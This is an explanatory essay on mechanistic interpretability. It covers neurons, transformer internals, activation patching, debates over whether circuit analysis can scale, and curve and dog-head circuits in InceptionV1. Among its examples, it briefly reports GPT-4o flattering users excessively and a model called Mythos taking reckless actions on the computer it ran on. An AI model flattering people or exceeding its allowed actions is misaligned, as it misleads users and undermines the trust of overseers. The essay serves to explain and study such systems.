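# Reverse engineering neural networks: what circuit analysis of vision models and transformers has and has not achieved

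## Background: trained networks and what reverse engineering one means

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, using the numbers inside the network as evidence. Researchers often call this reverse engineering. They start with a finished network, which nobody designed in detail, and try to work out what steps it carries out and why those steps produce its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the full ambition as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, a half-formal notation for sketching algorithms. This remains a distant goal for large language models.

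### Where the numbers come from

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, and multiplies and adds many times to produce other numbers, such as a score for each word that might come next. The calculation contains adjustable constants called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Programmers write the general form of the calculation, called the architecture, and the training procedure that sets the weights. Training starts from random weights. It runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules of training "but not the specific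 behaviors that emerge".

Anyone who has a trained network's file can look up every weight, run the network on any input and record every intermediate result. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a complete map of which brain cells connect to which would leave open whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. But nobody wrote the procedure that a network's weights encode, so there is no design document explaining what any of the weights are for.

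### Reading a single neuron

The smallest unit of the calculation is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and bias, which then stay fixed, while activations change with the input.

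Take a neuron with two inputs, a and b, each of them either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Let both weights be 2 and the bias −3, with a cut-off at zero:

activation = max(0, 2a + 2b − 3)

With both inputs off, the total is −3, which the cut-off turns into 0. With one input on, the total is −1, which also becomes 0. With both on, the total is 1, which the cut-off leaves unchanged. The neuron therefore computes "both inputs are on", and we can work this out from its three constants without running it. With a bias of −1 instead, the neuron responds whenever at least one input is on. With that bias and a weight of −2 on b, it responds only when a is on and b is off. A positive weight means that an input excites the neuron, and a negative weight means that the input inhibits it.

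This explanation is incomplete, because "both inputs are on" means little until we know what a and b represent. If a is "wheels low in the picture" and b is "windows above them", the neuron is a crude car detector. With other inputs, a neuron with the same three constants would detect something else. Voss and colleagues see finding out what the values represent as the recurring difficulty of reverse engineering, since observing them is easy.

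In a real network, a and b are usually the activations of other neurons. Neurons are arranged in layers. Those in one layer take the same inputs, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. No choice of weights will make a single neuron of this kind respond only when exactly one input is on (XOR), but two layers can do it. The first layer contains the both-on neuron from above and a second neuron that adds a and b. A neuron in the next layer takes the sum with weight 1 and the both-on neuron with weight −2. With one input on it gets 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on it gets 2 − 2 = 0. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the study of circuits in image networks, reported arrangements that implement AND, OR and XOR in a trained network, with visual properties such as the direction of a dog's head in place of a and b.

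### Two kinds of network

The network in that essay is convolutional, a design for images. Each neuron responds to a small window of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so a curve detector works equally well anywhere in the image. The connection from one detector to another is a small grid of weights, five by five for example, with one number for each relative position. Researchers can view this grid as a picture. Positive weights on its left side mean that the later neuron fires more strongly when the earlier one fires to its left. Early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later ones contain detectors for wheels or floppy ears. Most of the early circuit work used InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. According to Distill, the online journal that published that work, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group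 effort to examine one by one.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for building language models. The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which rewrites the usual equations in an equivalent form that is slower to run but easier to reason about.

Suppose the input is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, a step called embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each later part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its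 output back to it. The stream itself does no processing.

The vectors then go through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a plain network of neurons.) The attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. At position i, a head assigns a share of attention A<sub>ij</sub> to each position j up to and including i, and the shares add up to one. It extracts something from the vector x<sub>j</sub> at each of those positions, mixes the extracts in proportion to the shares, and adds the result to the stream at position i:

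x<sub>i</sub> → x<sub>i</sub> + W<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

The fixed weight matrices W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. The shares A<sub>ij</sub>, which depend on the text, determine where the information comes from. In the example, some head has to copy what the model has stored at "Dallas" to the final word for the model to use it there.

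The MLP layer holds neurons of the kind described above, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. It processes each position separately, so it can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. After the last block, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the end of the text.

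The final vector in the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. Because the unembedding is linear, the score for "Austin" is also a sum, with one term for each component. (Real models also rescale the vector along the way, which complicates the sums without changing the idea.) Each term gives only a component's direct effect on the answer, and a head in an early layer may matter mostly because of what later layers do with its output.

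### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers want to describe all this in larger units than single weights. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at some angle or a mention of a city. It may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. There is no settled definition of a feature, and Chris Olah, who led the early work at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, compares several in a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Requiring that people can put a feature into words excludes any they do not understand, while allowing any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car". Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a network's representation breaks down, though he admits that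 this is fuzzier.

A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the weighted connections through which they carry out part of the computation. The XOR arrangement above is a circuit of three neurons. The circuits Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features, though the researchers allowed that circuits could be much larger.

Researchers usually test whether a component does what they think it does by interfering with it. In ablation, they set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, and see which behaviour gets worse. Using the average is often safer, because the rest of the network may never receive an output of exactly zero in ordinary use, and a failure could then result from general disruption and reveal little about what the component does.

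Activation patching is a more specific test, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model completes the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". The researcher runs the model on both sentences, then repeats the Dallas run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the Oakland run. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", that activation carried information about the city or state. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not, unless another component carries the same information as a backup. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers replaced the features for Texas inside Claude with those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

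### The comparison with a compiled program

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from software. A programmer writes source code, with named variables and perhaps some comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of bare instructions for the processor. The names and comments usually do not survive. Somebody who has only the binary can still work backwards to a readable version, but it takes a lot of labour. Olah sets the two cases side by side as follows:

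| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

Olah emphasizes the last row. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing unless you know what x and y are, and x and y get their meaning from the instructions that use them. A reverse engineer has to decide which stretches of memory count as one variable, then work out the variables and instructions together. The same problem arises with a weight and the two features it connects.

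Unlike ordinary software, a trained network never had source code. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that training goes straight from an objective to the weights. So there is no original to recover, and no guarantee that a readable version exists. Someone reverse engineering a commercial program can assume that its programmers thought in terms of separate variables, but the same assumption about a network is a hypothesis. Olah gives a reason to expect that it partly holds. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store data in whole bytes. Features often do line up with neurons, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are also common. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces,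 the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

### Four steps

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation, and includes how the parts interact in the description. It helps to make the interactions a separate step, because a researcher can know what each part responds to without knowing how the parts produce the answer. The four steps are then to split the network into parts, describe each part, connect the parts, and test the result.

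A small example from OpenAI includes all of these steps. In the programming language Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how a small transformer picks the right mark. They split the model into individual neurons and the separate channels of its attention heads, pruned away whatever the task did not need, and described what was left. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. From the connections, the researchers worked out that an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. To test this explanation, they removed the rest of the model, and the circuit still did the task. When they instead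 deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed.

Few results are this clean, and OpenAI had made the analysis easier by training the model with the great majority of its weights forced to zero, so that there would be fewer connections to untangle. In an ordinary network, each step is harder and the order is less tidy. A failed test may mean that the description was wrong or that the network was divided into the wrong parts, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which.

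### Two series of papers

Researchers had studied individual neurons in image networks for years before anyone spoke of circuits. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons from their weights. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as the first article in Distill's Circuits thread, an open series of short papers, most of them about a single family of neurons or a single method. Voss and colleagues believed the project was the first to map the weights between a network's inner layers to meaningful algorithms. The last of the thread's nine articles, *Weight Banding*, is dated 8 April 2021.

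Work on language models started that December with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, the first in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. That paper covered only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3 already had 96 layers. By May 2024 the thread had reported features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and in March 2025 it published traces of how another, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes its answers to single prompts.

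## The argument for slow reverse engineering

Tracing circuits takes a lot of work, and there are quicker ways to form an opinion about how a network does something. You can test it, you can guess from how a person would do the same job or, if it is a language model, you can ask it. The case for reverse engineering is mostly a case that these shortcuts leave too much open. In steps, it runs:

1. Training selects networks for their behaviour, and does not favour procedures that people would recognise.
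2. Tests show what a network does only on the inputs that somebody tried.
3. A guess based on how people think may be wrong about a network.
4. A language model learned to talk about itself largely from human text, so its account need not match its mechanism.
5. Anyone who wants to know the mechanism therefore has to recover it from the weights and activations.

The programme also depends on two claims that the list leaves out: that the mechanism can be broken down into parts people can understand, and that no fast method will find those parts.

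### Training, tests and analogies

Training does not reward a network for using methods that people would find familiar. Networks might learn such methods anyway, and the early evidence on whether they do was mixed. Olah and colleagues expected a mess inside InceptionV1 and found curve detectors, which many people could have predicted. They also found neurons that fire when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These puzzled the team until they saw that the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background often looks like this. Nobody had predicted the method, but it made sense once it was understood. The safest premise is therefore that training does not guarantee a recognisable method.

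Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different texts of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, and a good sample can reveal a lot about ordinary use. But a sample cannot establish what happens in rare situations, or decide between two explanations that predict the same behaviour on every test. Olah said in 2023 that, for safety, he most wanted to be able to claim that a model would never deliberately do some particular thing in any situation. No amount of sampling can establish that. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a researcher at OpenAI, compares testing from outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each experiment yields a few bits of information, and together they can mislead. With a debugger that displays the program's internal state, programmers discover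 wrong assumptions they had not noticed making.

The practical importance of this is less clear. Potts (2025), himself an interpretability researcher, discusses an awkward example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and the fix was to change the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit behind the flattery. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing to assess risks in the near term, though he expects the tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

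Interpretability has the same weakness whenever it relies on examples. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, two critics of the programme, describe a case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different set of sentences, the neuron responded most to another kind. Studying the weights offers some protection against this problem. The three constants of the "both inputs are on" neuron from the previous section determine its output for every input, including untested ones, and Olah and colleagues note that claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematics.

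Sharkey and colleagues argue for reverse engineering on the grounds that analogies between networks and people fail. A language model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than humans do, and networks can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot. Even when people and networks can both do a task, they may rely on different cues. Some image networks recognise an elephant more by its skin texture than by its shape, and some recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. A small transformer that learned modular addition used Fourier transforms, whereas a person would probably carry digits.

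These cases show that the analogy can fail. How often it fails is an empirical question, and the fact that networks use different representations doesn't by itself mean we must reverse engineer them. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found the preference for texture without tracing any weights, by showing networks pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. A clever test can sometimes expose a strange method from outside, but the tester has to think of the method first or stumble on it. Nobody seems to have suspected the Fourier transforms before looking at the trained network.

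The obvious explanation for a model's mistake can be wrong, as a case from late 2024 shows. Many language models claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, which suggests that they were comparing 11 with 9, as a child might. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what the research lab Transluce found inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the strongest activations had previously been associated with the attacks of 11 September, dates in general or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Asking for an explanation would not have helped, since models responded with more reasons why 9.11 was bigger.

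### Two meanings of introspection

People use the word "introspection" for two shortcuts that fail for different reasons. A researcher may notice how their own mind does a task and assume that the network does it the same way. Or they may rely on the network's descriptions of how it works.

The researcher's version depends on people knowing how they do the task and on the network doing it the same way. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people know this. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell" applies to much skilled behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues add that even if language models did write the way people do, we would still not understand them, because nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write.

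A network's report about its own workings may be wrong because training on text rewards a model for producing the explanation a person would have written, including any mistakes people make about their own thinking. Nothing in that training compares the explanation with the weights. A report could still be accurate if some internal mechanism ties it to the state it describes. Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes experiments in which Claude named a concept that Anthropic's researchers had inserted into its activations. How often reports are accurate is therefore also an empirical question, and the case for slow reverse engineering rests only on the claim that nobody should take them on trust.

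Both kinds of introspection can still supply hypotheses. A researcher who suspects that a neuron detects curves can test the idea by building artificial curves and editing the weights, and if it survives, it doesn't matter that it began as a hunch. Untested hunches can mislead, as Alexander shows with an example from Anthropic's study of a model called Mythos, which sometimes took reckless actions on the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments, so suppressing them seemed likely to help, but it made Mythos more aggressive. Alexander's explanation is that those features had been part of the model's reasoning about why it should hold back.

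### Does it have to be slow?

The argument so far applies only to people who want to understand the mechanism, which may not be necessary for some purposes, such as catching a lie. One newer method trains a second model to describe the first model's activations in words. This is much faster than tracing connections, and it uses evidence from inside the network. But as Alexander notes, the second model is itself a black box, and people cannot learn from it how the first one works.

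The claim that no one will find a quick route to the mechanism is a forecast, and the usual evidence for it is how hard the work has been so far. Yudkowsky applauded Transluce's demonstration of a repair to a neural network, but he and Soares point out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained every number in it. Researchers who know which topics go with millions of a network's activations are still far from knowing everything that even one of them means. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the field between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. Because each generation of models is more complex, Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to see interpretability catching up at the current pace.

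Slow progress so far is only moderate evidence that the problem is hard. The same authors guess that interpretability in early 2025 had about 0.1 percent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 percent as much money. A field that small would probably be slow even if the problem were easier than it looks. In 2023, Olah was fairly optimistic that the work could scale, because AI might automate parts of it and recurring patterns might let researchers understand many circuits at once. He was more worried about superposition, because features that researchers cannot separate could produce behaviour they have never seen.

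### Small claims and the microscope

If reverse engineering has to go part by part, its early results will be small and mostly descriptive, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether a drawing of one circuit counts as science. *Zoom In* addresses this question. Interpretability researchers had not agreed on what to study or how to judge a result. Some wanted a benchmark and others wanted user studies, both of which tend to measure whether a method is useful. *Zoom In* favours the standard of the natural sciences, which is to make falsifiable claims about a particular network. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

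Slow reverse engineering is limited in scope, since a correct account of ten features leaves nearly all of the network unexplained. In 2020 the team hoped that, with enough effort, claims about a whole model's behaviour would break down into claims about circuits, and they presented this only as a hope.

*Zoom In* compared the study of circuits with early microscopy. By its account, microscopes contributed little to science for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and a whole science grew from it. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper presented its own three claims about networks as similarly speculative. The comparison is a good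 answer to anyone who thinks that only measurements count, but only studying networks can show whether they contain anything like cells.

In 2024, Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* warned that summary statistics can mislead. The four small datasets known as Anscombe's quartet share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, yet look completely different when plotted. Olah and Jermyn had made a similar mistake in their own work, where a new way of extracting features looked promising on summary statistics until somebody inspected the features. In place of statistical significance, they propose what they call the signal of structure, which is a pattern too intricate to be noise that could only have come from the object under study. They think the grids of weights between curve detectors meet this standard. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that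 supposedly influenced a network's output, may not, because the structure in the map could come from the picture. Hendrycks and Hiscott report this problem, with maps that barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.

A striking pattern shows that some structure exists, but a researcher can still misread what it is. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself in this kind of work. A successful prediction about the effect of editing weights is therefore better evidence for an interpretation than a beautiful picture of the weights.

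### Whether complex systems come apart

Hendrycks and Hiscott deny that patient reverse engineering will succeed. They argue that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so an explanation that fits in a paragraph would have to compress the model at least a billionfold. If that were possible, a far simpler model could presumably have done the same job. A summary that leaves out unusual cases can also miss risks, which often arise in those cases.

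An explanation of a neural network doesn't need to fit in a paragraph. It can be any length if people can consult it one part at a time, as programmers do with variables in Olah's 2022 comparison of networks with software. Olah also compares a network to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which would be extremely hard but not impossible to reverse engineer from scratch.

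That answer works only if the parts are separate, and the complexity argument puts that in doubt. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that even when researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by changing a different part of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their overall behaviour after researchers remove whole layers. Both findings count against any tidy division of a network into parts.

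The comparison with weather is less damaging, because circuit researchers do not work at the level of molecules either. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An explanation in terms of quantum fields would be useless, and people want one in terms of gears. Circuit researchers propose that features and circuits are the equivalent of gears in a neural network. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They also look inside the network, but they disagree with circuit researchers about how large the units of study should be and whether anyone needs to know how those units connect.

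Readers who discussed *Zoom In* online when it appeared raised a more general objection. One gave the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule. It is easy to predict what a single square will do next, but there is no obvious way to know its state after a million steps without running the whole grid. *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this idea, called computational irreducibility, to an advanced AI acting in the world, and argues that the most efficient way to predict the AI's behaviour would generally be to run it.

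Other readers replied that trained networks differ from computations designed to be unreadable, such as SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Networks learn from a world of recurring, predictable things like trees and cars, and they probably pick up some of that order. Even the Game of Life has stable patterns, and the Hashlife algorithm uses its repetition to skip far ahead in the simulation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a general version of this reply, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They call it a hypothesis, which seems right. Potts adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He grants that current methods may not be good enough.

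One reader of *Zoom In* worried that researchers might explain 95 percent of the weights while the other 5 percent held something dangerous. Another suggested rebuilding the network from the understood part alone and measuring how much worse it performs. This measures ordinary performance well but is poor at detecting rare behaviour, because a mechanism that matters on one input in a million hardly changes average performance. Even on ordinary performance, according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field uses weaker ones.

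The OpenAI researcher who wrote that essay thinks full understanding is worth attempting but concedes that it might not be possible. A reader who replied was more pessimistic, arguing that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, you would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it overturns your answer, which requires more detail than a person can hold. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of the field, has reached a similar view for practical reasons. In Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview, Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman systems. The guarantee Olah hopes for, which would cover every situation a model could be in, depends on whether full understanding is achievable, but an account of a single circuit can be correct either way.

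## Circuits in an image-recognition network

According to Olah (2020) in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reading a circuit requires understanding its neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them. InceptionV1 learned to sort ImageNet photographs into categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog, and the researchers had to work out what each neuron had learned to respond to. They referred to each neuron by a picture computed to activate it as strongly as possible, because a picture is easier to remember than a label like 4b:409.

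In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about what this work would find:

- **Features.** Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often single neurons, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

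If the universality claim were false, the programme could continue, but researchers would have to start almost from scratch with each new network. The programme depends on the other two claims, and the best evidence for them comes from a family of ten neurons.

### Curve detectors

The ten neurons, in a layer called mixed3b, each respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, at a different orientation. The team chose them because they fall between features that everyone accepted, such as the edge detectors in a network's first layer, and features that many researchers doubted, such as detectors for ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels for researchers to follow every connection back to the image. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report that they expected to understand the neurons in a week but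 spent months on them. They did most of the manual work on a single neuron, 3b:379.

Feature visualisation is one way to find out what excites a neuron. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the method establishes a cause and not just a correlation. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing pictures that differed from one another. But the method shows only what excites a neuron most, and a neuron that fires hardest for curves could still fire weakly for something unrelated.

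The team therefore looked at how 3b:379 responded to ordinary ImageNet photographs across its whole range of activations. The neuron fired in about 11 percent of cases. It responded most strongly to clean curves at the expected orientation, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines left it near its threshold, and curves more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation inhibited it most.

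Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might be a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that neuron's exact contribution to the total before the cut-off. They then made pictures of what the main contributors were responding to, and these showed the curves in each photograph.

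Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The labels matched the neuron's behaviour well at high activations, but at low activations the neuron often fired for photographs that Cammarata had marked as having no curve. Tracing the contributions to these activations revealed faint curves in many of the photographs, which Cammarata had missed partly because hours of looking at curves had produced afterimages. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's output. They called this figure conservative and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That may well be right, but the hand labels alone do not show that 3b:379 responds only to curves.

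Two more experiments tested orientation and shape. In one, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to respond, as expected if the neurons are rotated copies of one another. In the other, they drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at an angle produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

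The drawings also showed that the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also covered the circle of orientations unevenly, with two large gaps on one side and smaller ones opposite. The team's partial explanation was that the gaps were filled in part by other neurons, each of which responds to curves at two quite different orientations.

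In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing detectors using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Some of these features detected curves at the missing orientations. The autoencoder also split one of the double-curve neurons into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time. Gorton describes this as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey. Still, the results fit the original claim about features, which was about directions, better than they fit the practice of studying a network one neuron at a time.

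### From lines to a curve

All of these experiments treat the neuron as a box with an input and an output. The weights offer a separate check, because a curve detector ought to have weights that could detect a curve. In a convolutional layer, the total that a neuron computes at position p, before the cut-off, is

total(p) = b + Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> W<sub>k</sub>(d) x<sub>k</sub>(p + d)

Here b is the bias, k runs over the neurons of the previous layer, d runs over the relative positions in the window, and W<sub>k</sub> is the grid of weights from neuron k.

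An invented example with only three positions shows how this can turn lines into a curve. Suppose the previous layer detects rising, flat and falling lines, and we want a neuron to detect an arch, which rises at the lower left, is flat at the top and falls at the lower right. We give a weight of 1 to the matching line detector at each position, and −1 to the detectors for falling lines at the lower left and rising lines at the lower right. We set the bias to −2.

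| What is in the window | Lower left | Top | Lower right | Total with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat line across the top | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Rising line through the lower left | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bowl with its ends at the two lower positions | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Hatching in all three directions | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the dense hatching in the last row would excite the correct line detector at every position, and the neuron would respond to a texture as if it were an arch.

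InceptionV1 detects curves in stages. Its first layer consists largely of Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular angles. Two layers later, neurons detect longer lines and tiny curves made of short edges. The next layer, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors. These and line detectors supply most of the input to the ten curve detectors in mixed3b.

Olah and colleagues showed the last of these steps in detail. The grid of weights from an early curve detector to a full one at the same orientation is an arc of positive numbers surrounded by zeros and small negative numbers. The full detector therefore responds when the early one fires at point after point along the arc. An early detector with a slightly different orientation has its largest weights towards the end of the arc that it fits best. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc. Those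 negative weights probably explain why curve detectors in mixed3b do not respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3a respond to them weakly.

The researchers found the same pattern of weights, rotated to match, in a full curve detector for another orientation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), another article in the Circuits thread, describes such transformed copies of a feature and the symmetric weights that connect them.

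This account is simplified. InceptionV1 computes the connection in two stages with a cut-off between them, but the published grids show the stages multiplied together without the cut-off. The team also did not understand the role of many small weights.

Later layers provide further evidence that 3b:379 detects curves. Neurons that take strong input from the curve detectors include detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and their weights place each curve where it would fall in a circle or spiral. These connections would be hard to explain if 3b:379 detected clocks.

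### Writing the weights by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the curve-detection algorithm by trying to write it themselves. They wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of an untrained network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in a set of artificial curve detectors. They then showed the artificial and trained neurons the same drawn curves, which covered a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the trained ones.

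In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls hand-writing weights "a very high standard for understanding systems". It is a harder test than most explanations of neural networks have faced, since nobody can set the weights of hundreds of neurons from a vague account of lines and curves. It shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to make a curve detector. It is weaker evidence that the trained neurons do nothing else, because the match was approximate and drawn curves are much simpler than photographs, so a rare second function could go unnoticed. The hand labels and the traced contributions are better evidence on that question.

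### Dog heads and blurred backgrounds

Olah and colleagues offered a circuit for dog heads as a test of whether anyone can read the weights behind a feature more complicated than a curve. The circuit spans four layers. For three of them, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and the two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons at the end take positive input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The team called this pattern "unioning over cases".

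The positions of the weights also make sense. Neurons that detect a head joined to a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Where the two pathways meet, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snouts end up in the same place. The team was surprised that training had found such a precise method, since a cruder one, such as counting eyes, snouts and fur anywhere in the window, could have worked. Eye and fur detectors also connect to the final detectors by more direct routes, so the two pathways are only part of the mechanism.

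In the same 2020 talk, Olah reported that when the researchers removed this circuit's detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. *Zoom In* had called for this kind of prediction about the effect of an edit. It also announced a later article analysing the dog-head circuit in depth, but none of the nine articles that Distill lists in the thread is about it, so there is much less evidence for this circuit than for curves.

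*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) studies the neurons that had puzzled the team by responding to fine detail beside smoothness. It identifies fifteen of these high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a and explains how the network builds them. Two designs were plausible. The previous layer might already contain small detectors for a change from fine to smooth, which a larger detector could line up along an edge. Or it might contain separate detectors for fine texture and for smoothness, neither dependent on direction, which the larger detector could place on opposite sides.

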